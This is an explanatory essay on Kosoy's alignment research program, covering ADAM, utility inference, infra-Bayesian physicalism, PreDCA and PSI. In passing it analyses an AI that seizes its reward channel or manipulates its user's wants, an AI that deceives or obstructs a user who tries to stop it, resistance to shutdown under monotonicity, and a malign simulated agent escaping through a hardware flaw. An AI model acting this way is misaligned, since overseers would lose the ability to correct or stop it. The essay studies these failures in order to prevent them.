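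Changing the universal machine used to measure complexity changes the score by at most a constant. This is an advantage over the best-known earlier measure, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which defines a policy's intelligence as roughly its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this measure is entirely subjective, because a bad choice of machine can make even AIXI misbehave drastically. With some machines, AIXI repeats one action forever because it expects any other action to lead to a permanent hell. Legg and Hutter's measure also requires the reward to be one of the agent's observations, whereas ADAM considers every computable utility function.

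Kosoy left most other questions about ADAM open. Tossing coins can easily generate a complex policy, but Kosoy conjectures that most policies made this way have little agency. Another open question is how much agency a machine with a limited number of internal states can have. If each observation is a single bit, a machine with 1,000 states takes roughly 20,000 bits to describe. This limits its score, but it is unclear whether any such machine comes close to the limit.

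The unbounded version of ADAM has the same problem with exhaustive search. One commenter described a program that approximates the optimal policy for a goal U using an amount of computation given by the Ackermann function of k, which grows faster than any ordinary formula. Writing the program takes about c + K(U) + log k bits, where c is the length of the general search code. By a heuristic argument, its score can be as low as 2c + log k. If c is 100 and k is 1,000, this is about 210 bits, even though the program uses an astronomical amount of computation to pursue its goal. Kosoy agreed and said this is why she regards unbounded ADAM as a toy model. A realistic version would have to penalise computation.

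Another commenter doubted that simplicity is enough to identify anything worth calling a goal. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, probably has an energy function that is about as complex as its weights and reproduces the network's calculations when minimised. This function would reveal little about what the characters simulated by the model want. ADAM would give it a score near zero, since it is no simpler than the network. But a simpler function of the same type might compress the behaviour considerably while still describing weights and activations, and neither PreDCA's rule nor ADAM could exclude it.

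ADAM is also uncomputable as it stands. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more practical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, and gives algorithms for computing it. The measure applies to Markov decision processes and causal models, and works with either a known utility function or a class of candidates. It adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

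### How far behaviour determines a utility function

Even a perfect record of someone's choices can leave their values ambiguous, partly because choices depend on both beliefs and values. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 1, and they always carry one. They may think that rain has a 10% chance and that getting wet would lower their utility by 20, or that rain has a 40% chance and getting wet would lower it by 5. Going without the umbrella has an expected loss of 2 in both cases, so either would explain the choice.

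For this reason, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests inferring the product of the prior and the utility function instead of each separately. The ambiguity is harmless if the AI combines the inferred utility with the inferred beliefs, as Criterion A requires, but not if the AI uses its own beliefs. For example, an AI that puts the chance of rain at 15% would take the umbrella under the first account, where it expects a loss of 3 without it, but leave it at home under the second, where it expects a loss of only 0.75.

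Kosoy then considered the easier case in which the AI knows the prior. She did not expect the inferred utility to be stable for every system, since there is no canonical way to assign goals to a rock, but hoped that it would be for highly agentic ones. She conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI's policy for two computable utility functions U₁ and U₂, the two are locally equivalent. This means that around every history there is a neighbourhood in which

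U₁ = αU₂ + β

for some constants α > 0 and β. In the product topology, which Kosoy uses here, every neighbourhood of a history contains all histories that agree with it for long enough. The constants may differ from one neighbourhood to another. A change of this form does not affect how an agent ranks gambles, so the conjecture would have determined the utility function about as closely as anyone could want.

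The conjecture is false as stated. A commenter asked whether one could slightly alter the utility of outcomes far from anything the policy does. In Go, for example, valuing a strange losing position at −1.01 instead of −1 should not change the winning strategy. Kosoy confirmed the problem with a simple example. If U₂ is the same as U₁ except that it is zero after some action the optimal policy never takes, the same policy is optimal for both, but the two functions may disagree completely about outcomes after that action.

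Kosoy listed four possible repairs:

- let the utility depend only on observations and not on actions;
- use instrumental reward functions, a more restricted class;
- compare the two functions only on histories that the policy can produce;
- require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would not take.

She noted that the third might be too weak for an AI meant to outperform the user, and that it was unclear how to extend the fourth to imperfect agents.

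The first repair also has a counterexample. Let k be the number of successes an agent observes before its first failure, and let U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k). Suppose one action produces a success with probability at least 3/4, and the other produces a failure with probability at least 3/4. The first action is then optimal at every step under both utility functions. Near the history of endless success, local equivalence would require a constant α such that 2^(−k) = α × 3^(−k) for every large k. But α would have to equal (3/2)^k, which changes with k.

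The difference between the two functions can matter when an AI has options that the original agent lacked. Suppose the AI can choose between exactly one success and a gamble with a 60% chance of endless success and a 40% chance of none. One success is worth 0.5 under U₁ and about 0.67 under U₂, while the gamble is worth 0.6 under both. The AI should take the gamble if the agent's utility function is U₁ but not if it is U₂, and the agent's behaviour gives no evidence about which is correct.

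The policy in this counterexample always takes the same action, so it is very simple and has a low agency score. The commenter who proposed the counterexample suspected that the problem would persist for policies with infinite scores but could not easily construct a case. So some version of the conjecture may still hold for highly agentic policies, as Kosoy's note on the original statement suggests.

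Research on inverse reinforcement learning has more detailed results for ordinary Markov decision processes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2023) classifies the changes to a reward function that cannot be detected from different kinds of data. An optimal agent reveals only which actions are best. An agent that makes worse mistakes less often, according to a known formula, reveals more, because the frequency of each action indicates how good it is. Even then, two kinds of change to the reward function cannot be detected.

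One ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over a lifetime these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so this ambiguity does no harm.

The other changes how the reward is divided among the possible results of an action while keeping its expected value the same. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. They may value the win at 10 or the act of buying at 1. The expected reward is 1 either way, so they behave the same. If an AI could raise the chance of winning to 90%, the ticket would be worth 9 to someone who wants to win and still only 1 to someone who enjoys buying it. A powerful AI would often change such odds, so the ambiguity could lead it to misjudge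 which option the user would want.

A researcher who discussed Kosoy's earlier notes with her similarly objected that different utility functions can have the same optimal policy, a basic and long-established result in economics and decision theory. Kosoy replied that the AI's task is to act well according to the unknown utility function, which may not require identifying it. If the user were already optimal, copying the user would be enough. The interesting case is when the user does as well as possible with limited computing power and the AI has more. The reply narrows the problem, because the AI can ignore differences between utility functions that never affect a decision. But the lottery ticket and the gamble show that a more capable AI may face decisions where those differences matter.

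### Whether people have utility functions at all

The inference also assumes that the user has a utility function to infer. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences do not fully capture human values, and that a single utility function ignores the possibility that some values are incommensurable (not measurable on a common scale). They also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and point out that expected utility theory places no limits on which preferences are acceptable. They would instead have the people affected negotiate norms suited to an AI system's social role, such as that of an assistant, and align the system with those norms.

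Incommensurable values pose a problem. Someone choosing between careers as a musician and as a lawyer may regard neither as better. If the careers were exactly equal in value, an extra $1,000 a year for the lawyer should settle the matter, but for many people it would not. No utility function fits all these judgements, because it must assign one career a higher value or assign both the same value. Kosoy's rule would still return the function that fits best, and the AI might then steer the person towards law for a reason they consider trivial.

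Kosoy's main answer is the argument she uses to defend Criterion A, that normative questions already presuppose values. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that people have no values, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people have values and deny that one utility function can represent them.

Theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage derive expected utility from a few natural assumptions, one of which is that an agent can compare any two options. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy regards these theorems as evidence rather than proof, so doubts about one assumption do not refute the theory. She gives more weight to the success of fields built on expected utility, such as game theory and control theory. She thinks a useful objection would offer a demonstrably better alternative or identify a concrete problem that expected utility cannot solve. She accepts some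 departures from the standard theory, including infra-Bayesianism and quantilization, but notes that both arose from work on concrete problems and can still be restated in terms of expected utility.

Kosoy takes the same approach to the suggestion that a person consists of several agents, or has preferences that change over time. As in her work on delegation, she would start with the simplest model and extend it only if it proves inadequate. The theory may need an extension to cover such people, or their different parts may cooperate well enough to act as one agent.

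However, the success of game theory does not show that the utility function inferred for a particular person will be accurate enough. An error of at most δ in the inferred function adds at most 2δ to the AI's regret. But a person with incommensurable values may have no single true utility function from which to measure δ. One could still require the AI to do well by every function compatible with the person's judgements, which would leave the choice between music and law to that person. Norms based on social roles would need their own measure of success before anyone could prove a comparable bound.

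## PreDCA: finding the user in a model of the world

Kosoy's scoring rule finds a utility function for an agent whose policy the AI already knows. To apply the rule to the user, the AI must first find the user among the many physical objects in its model of the world.

Suppose a programmer starts the AI at noon. Her cat has spent the morning next to the computer and could have bitten through the power cable. Aliens on a planet a hundred light-years away could have invaded the Earth long ago. Any of the three could have prevented the AI from existing, but it should serve only the programmer.

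### A description without a viewpoint

AIXI describes the world as a relation between its own actions and observations, so the programmer is only a pattern in the pixels of a camera. Scientific theories don't work this way. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that a theory may be simple when its equations are about particles or fields, but equations for the colours on a person's retina would be extremely complicated.

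Kosoy and Appel developed an alternative in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), partly because of how an agent that thinks in pixels treats exceptions to the laws of nature. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, every pixel turns black. In pixel terms, "physics changes when every pixel is black" takes only a few more bits to state than ordinary physics, so the agent would take the idea seriously. In physical terms, the same exception is very complex, because stating it requires picking out one camera from all the matter in the universe.

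An agent like AIXI also takes its own existence for granted. It cannot favour a theory because that theory explains how the agent came to exist, as people can with the theory of evolution. It also cannot consider a world in which it never existed. PreDCA depends on such worlds, because the AI has to recognise who could have prevented it from existing.

A physicalist agent describes the whole universe, including itself, from the outside. It then locates itself by working out which inputs the universe runs its source code on.

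Kosoy and Appel also define values in terms of computations, so a utility function depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. They do this because someone who wants more paperclips may learn that the world consists of quantum fields, whose equations contain no term for paperclips. For a selfish agent, the relevant computations are those of its own program, and for an agent that wants diamonds, they are simulations of the physics that defines a diamond.

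All utility functions then have the same domain, so the AI can adopt the programmer's utility function directly. If her utility depended on what she sees and the AI's on what its camera records, someone would first have to translate between the two.

### Which programs the world runs

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. Kosoy and Appel call a complete list of outputs, one for each program, a computational universe. Most computational universes are wrong. For example, 7 × 9 is 16 in some of them. The AI needs the wrong ones because it cannot work out every output in advance, and because they let it consider what would follow if an output were different.

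This gives a test for whether the world runs a program. It does if and only if something physical, such as a display or a computer's memory, would be different if the program's output were different. For example, suppose a computer uses the AKS algorithm, which determines whether a number is prime, to check 2^82,589,933 − 1 and displays the result. This number is prime, so the display would look different if the output had been "composite", and the world therefore runs this program.

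The formal version of the test is the bridge transform. Let y be a computational universe and x a physical state. Let α be the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The world runs a program if every member of α gives that program the same output. A hypothesis Θ is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Its bridge transform consists of all distributions over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

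1. The computational universe y always belongs to α.
2. Take any rule s that turns each y into some computational universe s(y). Apply the rule, drop the cases where s(y) is not in α, and ignore α. The resulting distribution over pairs belongs to Θ.

Under the second condition, the hypothesis must still allow the result of any change to the outputs that the physical facts leave open. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and a lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. When the output is 1 and the lamp is on, α cannot be {0, 1}, because changing the output to 0 would give an output of 0 with the lamp on, which Θ excludes. So α must be {1}, and the world runs the program. If the lamp has nothing to do with the program, Θ allows all four combinations of output and lamp state, and α can be {0, 1}.

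The connection can also be partial. Suppose the lamp shows the output correctly 90% of the time. This is equivalent to copying the program's output 80% of the time and lighting at random otherwise. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this, the highest probability that the world does not run the program is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the lamp's behaviour for the two outputs. Here d is 0.8, so the probability is at most 20%.

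The test requires infra-Bayesian hypotheses. To leave an output open, Θ must allow the same physical state both with the output certainly 0 and with the output certainly 1. A single probability distribution cannot do this because it gives each output one probability. Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform would imply that the world is always running more or less every program.

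### Finding the precursors

The AI looks for programs that the world runs and that take in observations and produce actions. Such a program counts as an agent if some utility function gives it a high agency score, which is true of the programmer, the cat and the aliens.

Infinitely many programs would have produced the programmer's recorded behaviour, but they differ in what they would do in other situations. PreDCA picks the one with the highest agency score.

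An agent is a precursor if it has an alternative policy under which the world would never have run the AI's program. To evaluate an alternative policy, the AI considers only the computational universes in which the agent's program outputs that policy's actions. Kosoy and Appel apply this requirement only to situations that the agent really reached, meaning that the world also ran all the agent's earlier choices. Otherwise an agent would be responsible for copies of itself with false memories, and it could not learn from experience without trusting its own memory.

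An agent can be a precursor without having intended anything. The cat knows nothing about AI, but it is a precursor because "bite the cable at eleven" is among the policies it could have followed. The programmer's parents are precursors too, and so are the engineers who kept the power on. A storm could also have cut the power, but it is not a precursor because it is not an agent.

The AI cannot check every program and every alternative policy, so it has to estimate the quantities in the definitions. It would improve its estimates as it learned more about the world.

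### Choosing the user

One way to narrow the list is by how quickly each agent can affect the AI. When the programmer presses a key, the AI receives the signal within a fraction of a second. A decision by the aliens takes at least a hundred years to affect the AI. The decision by the programmer's parents to have children affected it only after decades.

The cat is harder to exclude, since it can walk across the keyboard. Kosoy's original proposal included a rough model of human cognition for such cases, which the AI would use to discard non-human agents. If a colleague were sitting beside the programmer, both would pass this filter. The AI could then serve a combination of their utility functions, perhaps weighted by how likely each is to be the user.

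Later in 2022, Kosoy decided that the model of human cognition was unnecessary. Every agent with a sufficiently fast causal connection to the AI would count as a user, and the AI would discard any hypothesis with no user or more than one. If both the programmer and her cat were within the threshold, the AI would discard the true hypothesis. The criterion would have to exclude the cat, perhaps because it hardly responds to anything on the screen. The classification of users must also handle hypotheses in which the AI is inside a simulation and the agent closest to it is whoever runs the simulation.

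### Serving the programmer as she was at noon

In the last step, the AI infers a utility function for the programmer as she was just before the AI started, and follows the policy that maximises this function.

If the AI serves the preferences the programmer had at noon, it has no incentive to tamper with a reward signal or to change what she wants. The table gives illustrative values for three courses of action by three standards.

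| Action after noon | Reward received | Programmer's utility as it is afterwards | Programmer's utility at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with her project | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Persuade her to want something trivial | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Seize the reward channel | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Helping the programmer is the best choice only by the last standard. PreDCA has no reward channel for the AI to seize, and nothing the AI does after noon can change what she wanted at noon.

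The AI can still learn about her after noon, for example by reading her old letters or watching how she reacts to its first results. Her reactions are evidence about the person she was, but the AI gains nothing by distorting them. If it pressured her into praising its work, it would attribute the praise to the pressure and learn little about her values.

A mistake in the inference could still be serious. If the AI is confident in the wrong utility function and the programmer tries to stop it, she becomes an obstacle to maximizing that function. Her protest would count only as evidence about what she wanted at noon, and an AI that was already certain might ignore it. Fixing the user in the past removes the incentive to change the target, but the AI may still have reasons to deceive or obstruct her in pursuit of that target. Whether it does depends on how accurately it has inferred how much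 she minds being deceived. In 2022, the AI researcher Martín Soto raised a separate worry that the protocol could lock in the values of one moment.

### Running a program or knowing its output

Soto's technical objections of 2022 concern the physicalist framework itself. The first is that the test for running programs can count a program as running when it is not. For example, two programs might examine the same formal system. One tries to prove the system consistent by finding a model of it, which is a mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms. The other tries to prove it inconsistent by deriving a contradiction. At most one can succeed. Suppose the world runs only the first program and it finds a model. If the second had found a contradiction, the first could not have found its model and the world would look different, so the test counts both programs as running.

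The prime number above is a real example of this. It has nearly 25 million digits, which makes AKS far too slow to use on it. Mathematicians used a faster method to show that it is prime. But if AKS output "composite" for this number, the faster method would have too. An AI that knows both methods are correct must therefore conclude that the world runs AKS on this number, even though no computer has done so.

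Kosoy had already acknowledged that the test detects which outputs the universe has information about. Soto considered this a defect, since people care about what actually runs, and he doubted that anyone could fix it without substantially changing the framework.

In the comments, Kosoy defended the feature, saying she would count a program as an uploaded human if it were known to be functionally equivalent to one. Soto replied with a harder case, in which program P looks for a model of some axioms and program Q simulates a person in a room with a computer. The simulated computer gives the person an electric shock if it derives a contradiction from the same axioms, and Q outputs whether the person screamed. If we know that one of the two searches will finish in time, Q's output is always the opposite of P's. A computer that runs only P would then seem to contain a person who might be in pain.

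Kosoy answered that a real or simulated room with a person in it involves many other computations, covering everything the person does throughout the process. A computer running P has information about only one bit, whether the person would scream. The bridge transform does not count the other computations as running, so there is no person. Soto accepted this.

The answer also keeps PreDCA from mistaking a single fact that depends on the programmer's thinking for a second programmer, because an agent is a whole policy, with responses to many different observations. Some strange cases remain unresolved. For example, a sufficiently detailed recording of her brain activity would carry the same information as the activity itself, so the test seems unable to distinguish the two.

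### Copies that do not add up

Soto's second objection is that the framework does not define how many times the world runs a computation. The set α records which outputs the physical facts determine, so once one calculator has worked out 7 × 9, a second calculator doing the same calculation does not change α. The same holds for minds. Kosoy told a reader of the original article that it matters only whether an agent sees a red room, regardless of where the copy that sees it is.

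Kosoy has philosophical arguments that reality is like this, and Soto considered them valid, but he was concerned about the user. Suppose the user believes that two identical simulated people in pain are twice as bad as one. No utility function in the framework can express this belief, so the AI would have to attribute some other values to her. Even if she would give up the belief after long reflection, the AI's architecture would have ruled it out in advance.

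The problem hardly arises for ordinary people. No two of them have exactly the same experiences, and even a small difference makes their computations distinct, so the AI can still care about how many people are ill. The problem would matter if software minds became common, because someone could then run a thousand exact copies of one mind. A programmer who cares about the number of copies would disagree with the AI serving her about whether running a thousand was a thousand times as important as running one.

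### Why more computation can never be worse

Kosoy and Appel had raised Soto's third objection themselves. In the example of the lamp that has nothing to do with the program, α can be {0, 1}, but it can also be {1}, which passes both conditions because it leaves no other output to change to. The same is true of every program, so the AI can never be certain that the world does not run a given program, though it can sometimes be certain that it does. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might reveal small-scale features that depend on further computations.

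An infra-Bayesian agent judges its choices by the worst case, so this uncertainty restricts the values it can have. Suppose the programmer assigns a value of 1 to a joyful life and −5 to a tormented one. Whatever the AI does, it must allow that the world might run the tormented life.

| Lives the world definitely runs | Programmer's utility | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −5 |
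| The joyful life | 1 | −4 |
| The tormented life | −5 | −5 |
| Both | −4 | −4 |

The worst-case value in each row is the lowest utility of any world that runs at least those lives. This value is the same with or without the tormented life, so the AI has no reason to prevent that life or avoid creating it.

Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle. Running more computations in the world can never lower an agent's utility. No outcome is therefore worse than the destruction of everything, and adding an unconnected world can never do harm. For a selfish agent, no outcome is worse than death, and Kosoy and Appel note that this gives it a reason to resist being shut down.

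People can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle seems to contradict human values. In PreDCA it would distort the AI's inference about what the user wants as well as the AI's choices. If the programmer has spent years campaigning against factory farming, the simplest explanation is that she wants fewer suffering animals, but no permitted utility function has this form. The AI would have to explain her campaign in some other way, such as an attempt to create more happy animals, and might then help her with the wrong thing.

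Asked how the framework could describe human beings, Kosoy replied that she did not know. She and Appel had suggested four possibilities, in rough order of plausibility:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, because nothing in their evolution required it, and describing them needs a separate theory of agents with a viewpoint in a physicalist universe.
- The formalism contains a mistake.
- Someone who seems to prefer death to a bad life may really be giving some probability to an afterlife, since nobody has learned from experience what follows their own death.
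- The principle is right, and people should accept its odd consequences.

The third possibility is a way to represent such preferences as unusual beliefs, but an AI that took it literally would attribute to the programmer beliefs she would deny having. About a year later, Kosoy still regarded monotonicity as the strongest objection to the formalism, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. Even so, she thought PreDCA was the most promising direction she knew of for solving alignment.

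### A repair and what it costs

Marcus Ogren presents a repair in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), crediting Kosoy with all the mathematics. The repair replaces the original bridge transform with a conservative version, which starts with the distributions in the original transform that leave α as large as possible. In effect, the AI assumes that the world runs no more computations than its hypothesis requires. The conservative version then adds every distribution that results from changing the outputs within α, and all mixtures of these.

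For the lamp unrelated to the program, the only remaining set is {0, 1}, so the world does not run the program. For the lamp that copies the output, α is still {1}. The AI can now be confident that the world does not run the tormented life. A world with neither life has its proper value of 0, and preventing the tormented life is worth 5.

The repair could also affect how the AI thinks. To predict how the programmer would react to something terrible, a powerful AI might simulate her in so much detail that the simulated programmer would actually experience it. Under the monotonicity principle, the AI could never count this against running the simulation. A non-monotonic agent can have a reason to avoid the simulation and narrow down the answer with rules of thumb instead. Ogren notes that such reluctance may interfere with learning. As one remedy, he suggests letting the agent ignore the moral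 harm of computations on a single trusted computer.

Kosoy and Appel had considered almost the same repair in 2021 and described it as easy, but rejected it because it breaks a property called refinement, under which making a hypothesis more specific can rule out possibilities but never add any. They expected that losing this property would damage an agent's ability to learn.

Ogren confirms the loss with a small counterexample. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 2, and there is only one possible physical state. If the hypothesis allows both outputs, the conservative transform implies that the world does not run the program. If a more specific hypothesis allows only the output 1, then α is {1}, and the world runs the program. An agent that moved from the first hypothesis to the second would have to accept a possibility it had excluded.

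The original transform handles the first hypothesis more cautiously, since it allows any connection between computation and physics. The conservative one treats the absence of a known connection as proof that there is none. Under the conservative transform, an AI whose hypothesis left everything about a machine open could be certain, before examining the machine, that no mind was running on it. The AI might then overlook suffering there. The original transform, however, prevents the AI from caring about suffering.

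The basic mathematics of the repair is complete for finite sets of programs and physical states. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the conservative transform always produces a valid belief about which computations the world runs. The transform can also produce every such belief, including beliefs that certain programs are not running, and applying it a second time changes nothing. Under the monotonicity principle, a selfish agent with several copies could care only about the best-off copy. The repair allows many other ways of weighing copies that have different experiences.

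Physicalist agents still have no learning theory, which Ogren calls the biggest remaining hole. Researchers first have to define regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes learning possible, and then prove that some agent's regret is small. Until they do, PreDCA has no counterpart to the theorems about delegation and cautious imitation. It is also unknown whether the loss of refinement will prevent such a theorem, as Kosoy and Appel's original worry would suggest.

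## Physicalist superimitation, the successor to PreDCA

In 2023 Kosoy restated PreDCA under the name physicalist superimitation (PSI). As before, the AI looks for agents among the computations its world runs, picks out the user, infers a utility function from the user's whole policy, and serves the user as they were before it started. But it now considers every agent in the world, not just those that could have prevented it from existing. It finds the user by cause and effect alone, and measures agency with ADAM instead of g. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also describes the guarantee that PSI should eventually meet, and outlines an argument that it could.

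### Serving someone's goals better than they do

In superimitation, an agent called the imitator receives the policy of another agent, the original, and must pursue the original's goals significantly better than the original does. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner usually tries only to match the person it watches, or to outperform them just by making fewer random mistakes.

A goal is hard to infer from behaviour that serves it poorly. Kosoy presumes that an AI can infer the original's utility function more or less exactly only in the limit where the original's agency score goes to infinity. In that limit the original is already optimal, so the imitator cannot improve on it. The imitator could improve on a less capable original, but errors in the inferred utility function may cancel the gain.

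Suppose the inferred utility function never differs from the true one by more than δ. An AI that perfectly maximises the inferred function then has a regret of at most 2δ, so it is certain to do better than the original only if 2δ is smaller than the original's regret. The table shows three invented cases.

| Original | Original's regret | Error δ | AI's regret, at most | Guaranteed improvement |
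|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | None |
| Competent | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nearly perfect | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.03 | None |

Nobody has shown that people resemble the competent original. Kosoy concludes that the theory needs some mechanism that gives the imitator an advantage, and considers several.

One advantage the AI can have over the original is a better set of actions and observations. Suppose the original runs a greenhouse with a heater that is either on or off and a thermometer that shows whole degrees. The AI has a heater with a hundred settings and a thermometer that shows hundredths of a degree. Each of the AI's settings counts as either on or off, and each of its readings rounds to a whole degree, so every history of the AI's actions and observations translates into one the original could have had. The AI maximises the original's utility for the translated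 history, and can do better because it notices a frost sooner.

This utility is flawed because it depends on the agent's own observations. If the original loves warm evenings among the flowers, the AI succeeds whenever its sensors record such an evening, even if the original is somewhere else.

Alternatively, the AI could act alongside the original, see everything the original sees and does, and maximise utility for the original's experiences. This resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot work towards a goal that only the person knows. Here, however, the AI knows the person's full policy in advance. Such an AI might feed the person pleasant illusions, like the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine". It is also unclear how to build an AI that observes everything a person does.

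Kosoy hopes that a theory in which utility does not depend on observations would remove these faults. She would still find both mechanisms disappointing, because the AI's advantage would come from better instruments, not better thinking. Such a system might not be able to compete with other AIs.

She therefore prefers to give the AI more computing power. Her framework of metacognitive agents treats running a program as an action and the program's output as an observation. Suppose the original wants the shortest delivery route through twenty towns. There are about 60 quadrillion possible routes, and the original can compare only a few hundred. Their choices still reveal the goal, because they always take the shortest route they have found and miss the optimum only because they can compare so few. An AI with faster hardware can compare many more.

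Kosoy expects the mathematics to involve a limit where both agents can run every computation, with the AI approaching it faster. The original would then become capable enough for the AI to infer its goals, while the AI stayed ahead. No theorem yet shows this. The AI would also have to distinguish a lack of computing power from a preference. An original who never takes mountain roads may dislike them or may not have thought of them.

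### From hypotheses to a policy

To imitate a person, the AI needs to know where the person's inputs and outputs are. They could be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical signals at the edge of the brain or the cortex. An inner monologue might count too. Even if the designers chose a boundary and attached sensors to the user's muscles, the AI might learn to imitate whatever produces the sensor readings.

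In PSI, the boundary follows from the agency measure, which selects sequences of computations that score highly as agents. Kosoy does not know what it would select in a human. She suspects a metacognitive version of ADAM would treat parts of a person's mental life as actions and observations. The AI's evidence about the person's values would then include thoughts as well as visible behaviour.

The full specification is as follows:

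1. For each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents.
2. It identifies the user among them.
3. It discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
4. It infers the user's utility function.
5. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, counting in each hypothesis the utility of that hypothesis's own user.

For step 2, Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with the user. The user reads the AI's output on a terminal, and the AI watches the user through a camera. Early in the AI's history, its causal loop with the user is therefore shorter and tighter than its loop with any other agent. The designers must set the agency threshold correctly and make sure nothing else in the room passes it. Otherwise, Kosoy warns, the AI could mistake something else in the room, such as an insect, for the user.

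The five steps define what the AI should maximise, but not how to compute it. Kosoy compares this with small Markov decision processes, for which efficient algorithms come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour without tracking every hypothesis. She hopes a feasible algorithm can approximate PSI in the same way, but its details are unknown.

### Bargaining between possible users

Kosoy doubts that step 5 is the best way to combine the users of different hypotheses, partly because it does not allow for acausal trade. In such a trade, parties who cannot communicate each do something for the other because they expect the other to reason the same way. Optionally, the AI can infer each possible user's prior as well as their utility function, then apply Nash bargaining, which picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Here, the outcome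 without an agreement is the policy from step 5.

Suppose there are two hypotheses. In world 1 the user is Ann, who wants medical research, and in world 2 the user is Ben, who wants space exploration. The AI has one budget and learns which world it is in before spending it. Spending a share s of the budget on someone's goal gives that person a utility of √s, so each additional dollar adds less utility. Ann and Ben each consider the two worlds equally likely and care about what happens in both.

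| Spending in world 1 | Spending in world 2 | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on medicine | All on space | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 64% medicine, 36% space | 36% medicine, 64% space | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 36% medicine, 64% space | 36% medicine, 64% space | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.03 |

Step 5 gives the policy in the first row, because only Ann's utility counts in world 1 and only Ben's in world 2. Ann and Ben would both prefer either of the other two policies. Nash bargaining picks the second of these three.

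The choice does not depend on the units of utility. Doubling all of Ben's figures would double every product, so the second policy would still have the largest. The same change would make a rule that maximised the sum of the two utilities switch to the third policy.

The bargain also means that if Ann is the real user, the AI spends 36% of her budget on the wishes of a man who does not exist. Ann would have accepted this given her prior, but might regret it once she knew which world she was in. An unweighted product also gives users from far-fetched hypotheses as much say as anyone else, so a complete version would presumably need weights.

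### Sharing the user's values and beliefs

Kosoy wants to prove that PSI meets Criterion A, under which the AI maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. She divides the criterion into axiological alignment, which means that the AI has the user's utility function, and epistemic alignment, which means that it starts from the user's beliefs. Axiological alignment is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment. Epistemic alignment implies inner alignment, the absence of malign agents among the models that a learning algorithm produces.

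An AI can have one kind of alignment without the other. Suppose an AI wants exactly what its user wants, but believes it is in a simulation whose owners will cure every disease if it gives them control of its computer. It would hand over control because it cares about the user.

Epistemic alignment faces another danger besides simulation hypotheses. If a metacognitive AI is certain that running a program only produces an output, it could simulate a malign agent that exploits a hardware flaw and escapes. Kosoy suggests slightly randomising the code the AI runs each time, presumably because such an exploit would depend on the details of the code.

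Axiological alignment depends on the success of ADAM and on what kind of agents people are. Unlike a physicalist agent, a Cartesian one, such as AIXI, describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations. In 2023 Kosoy saw three ways to proceed:

- If people are physicalist agents, the AI can be one too and adopt the user's utility function directly. At the time, this required an explanation of how the monotonicity principle could fit human values.
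- If people are Cartesian agents, the AI could be "transcartesian", meaning that it gives the user's viewpoint the special status that a Cartesian agent gives its own. Kosoy had only an early sketch of such an agent.
- A physicalist AI could also translate a Cartesian user's utility function into its own terms. Under monotonicity, the translation would lose any wish that certain computations not run. Kosoy thought this might matter little, because the AI would have no strong reason to run them.

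The conservative bridge transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the monotonicity problem from the first and third options, but it does not settle which kind of agent people are or how to translate between the two.

### The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture

The argument for epistemic alignment depends on Kosoy's Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. It says that two infra-Bayesian physicalist agents will end up with similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. This statement is informal, and "beliefs" refers to how the agents behave, because physicalist agents do not have an update rule in the ordinary sense.

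The conjecture is false for Cartesian agents. Suppose Alice runs a government and Bob is her assistant. Simulators in another universe, A, would gain by deceiving Alice but have no interest in Bob. For Alice, the hypothesis that her observations come from a simulation in A may be short, because her influence picks her out as the target. If it is 10 bits shorter than the ordinary hypothesis that she is not in a simulation, it has about a thousand times the prior weight. Bob's version has to specify an unimportant person inside someone else's simulation. If it is 20 bits longer than the ordinary hypothesis, it has about a millionth of the prior weight. Alice and Bob see much the same things, but Alice is almost sure that she is in a simulation and Bob is almost sure that he is not.

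If Alice and Bob are both physicalists, neither can change the length of their description of the world by putting themselves at its centre. Alice sees Bob every day, so anyone who wants to deceive her has to simulate him too. Universe A therefore also runs Bob's program, and a physicalist Bob has to consider that he may be in A. He and Alice should give A about the same credence.

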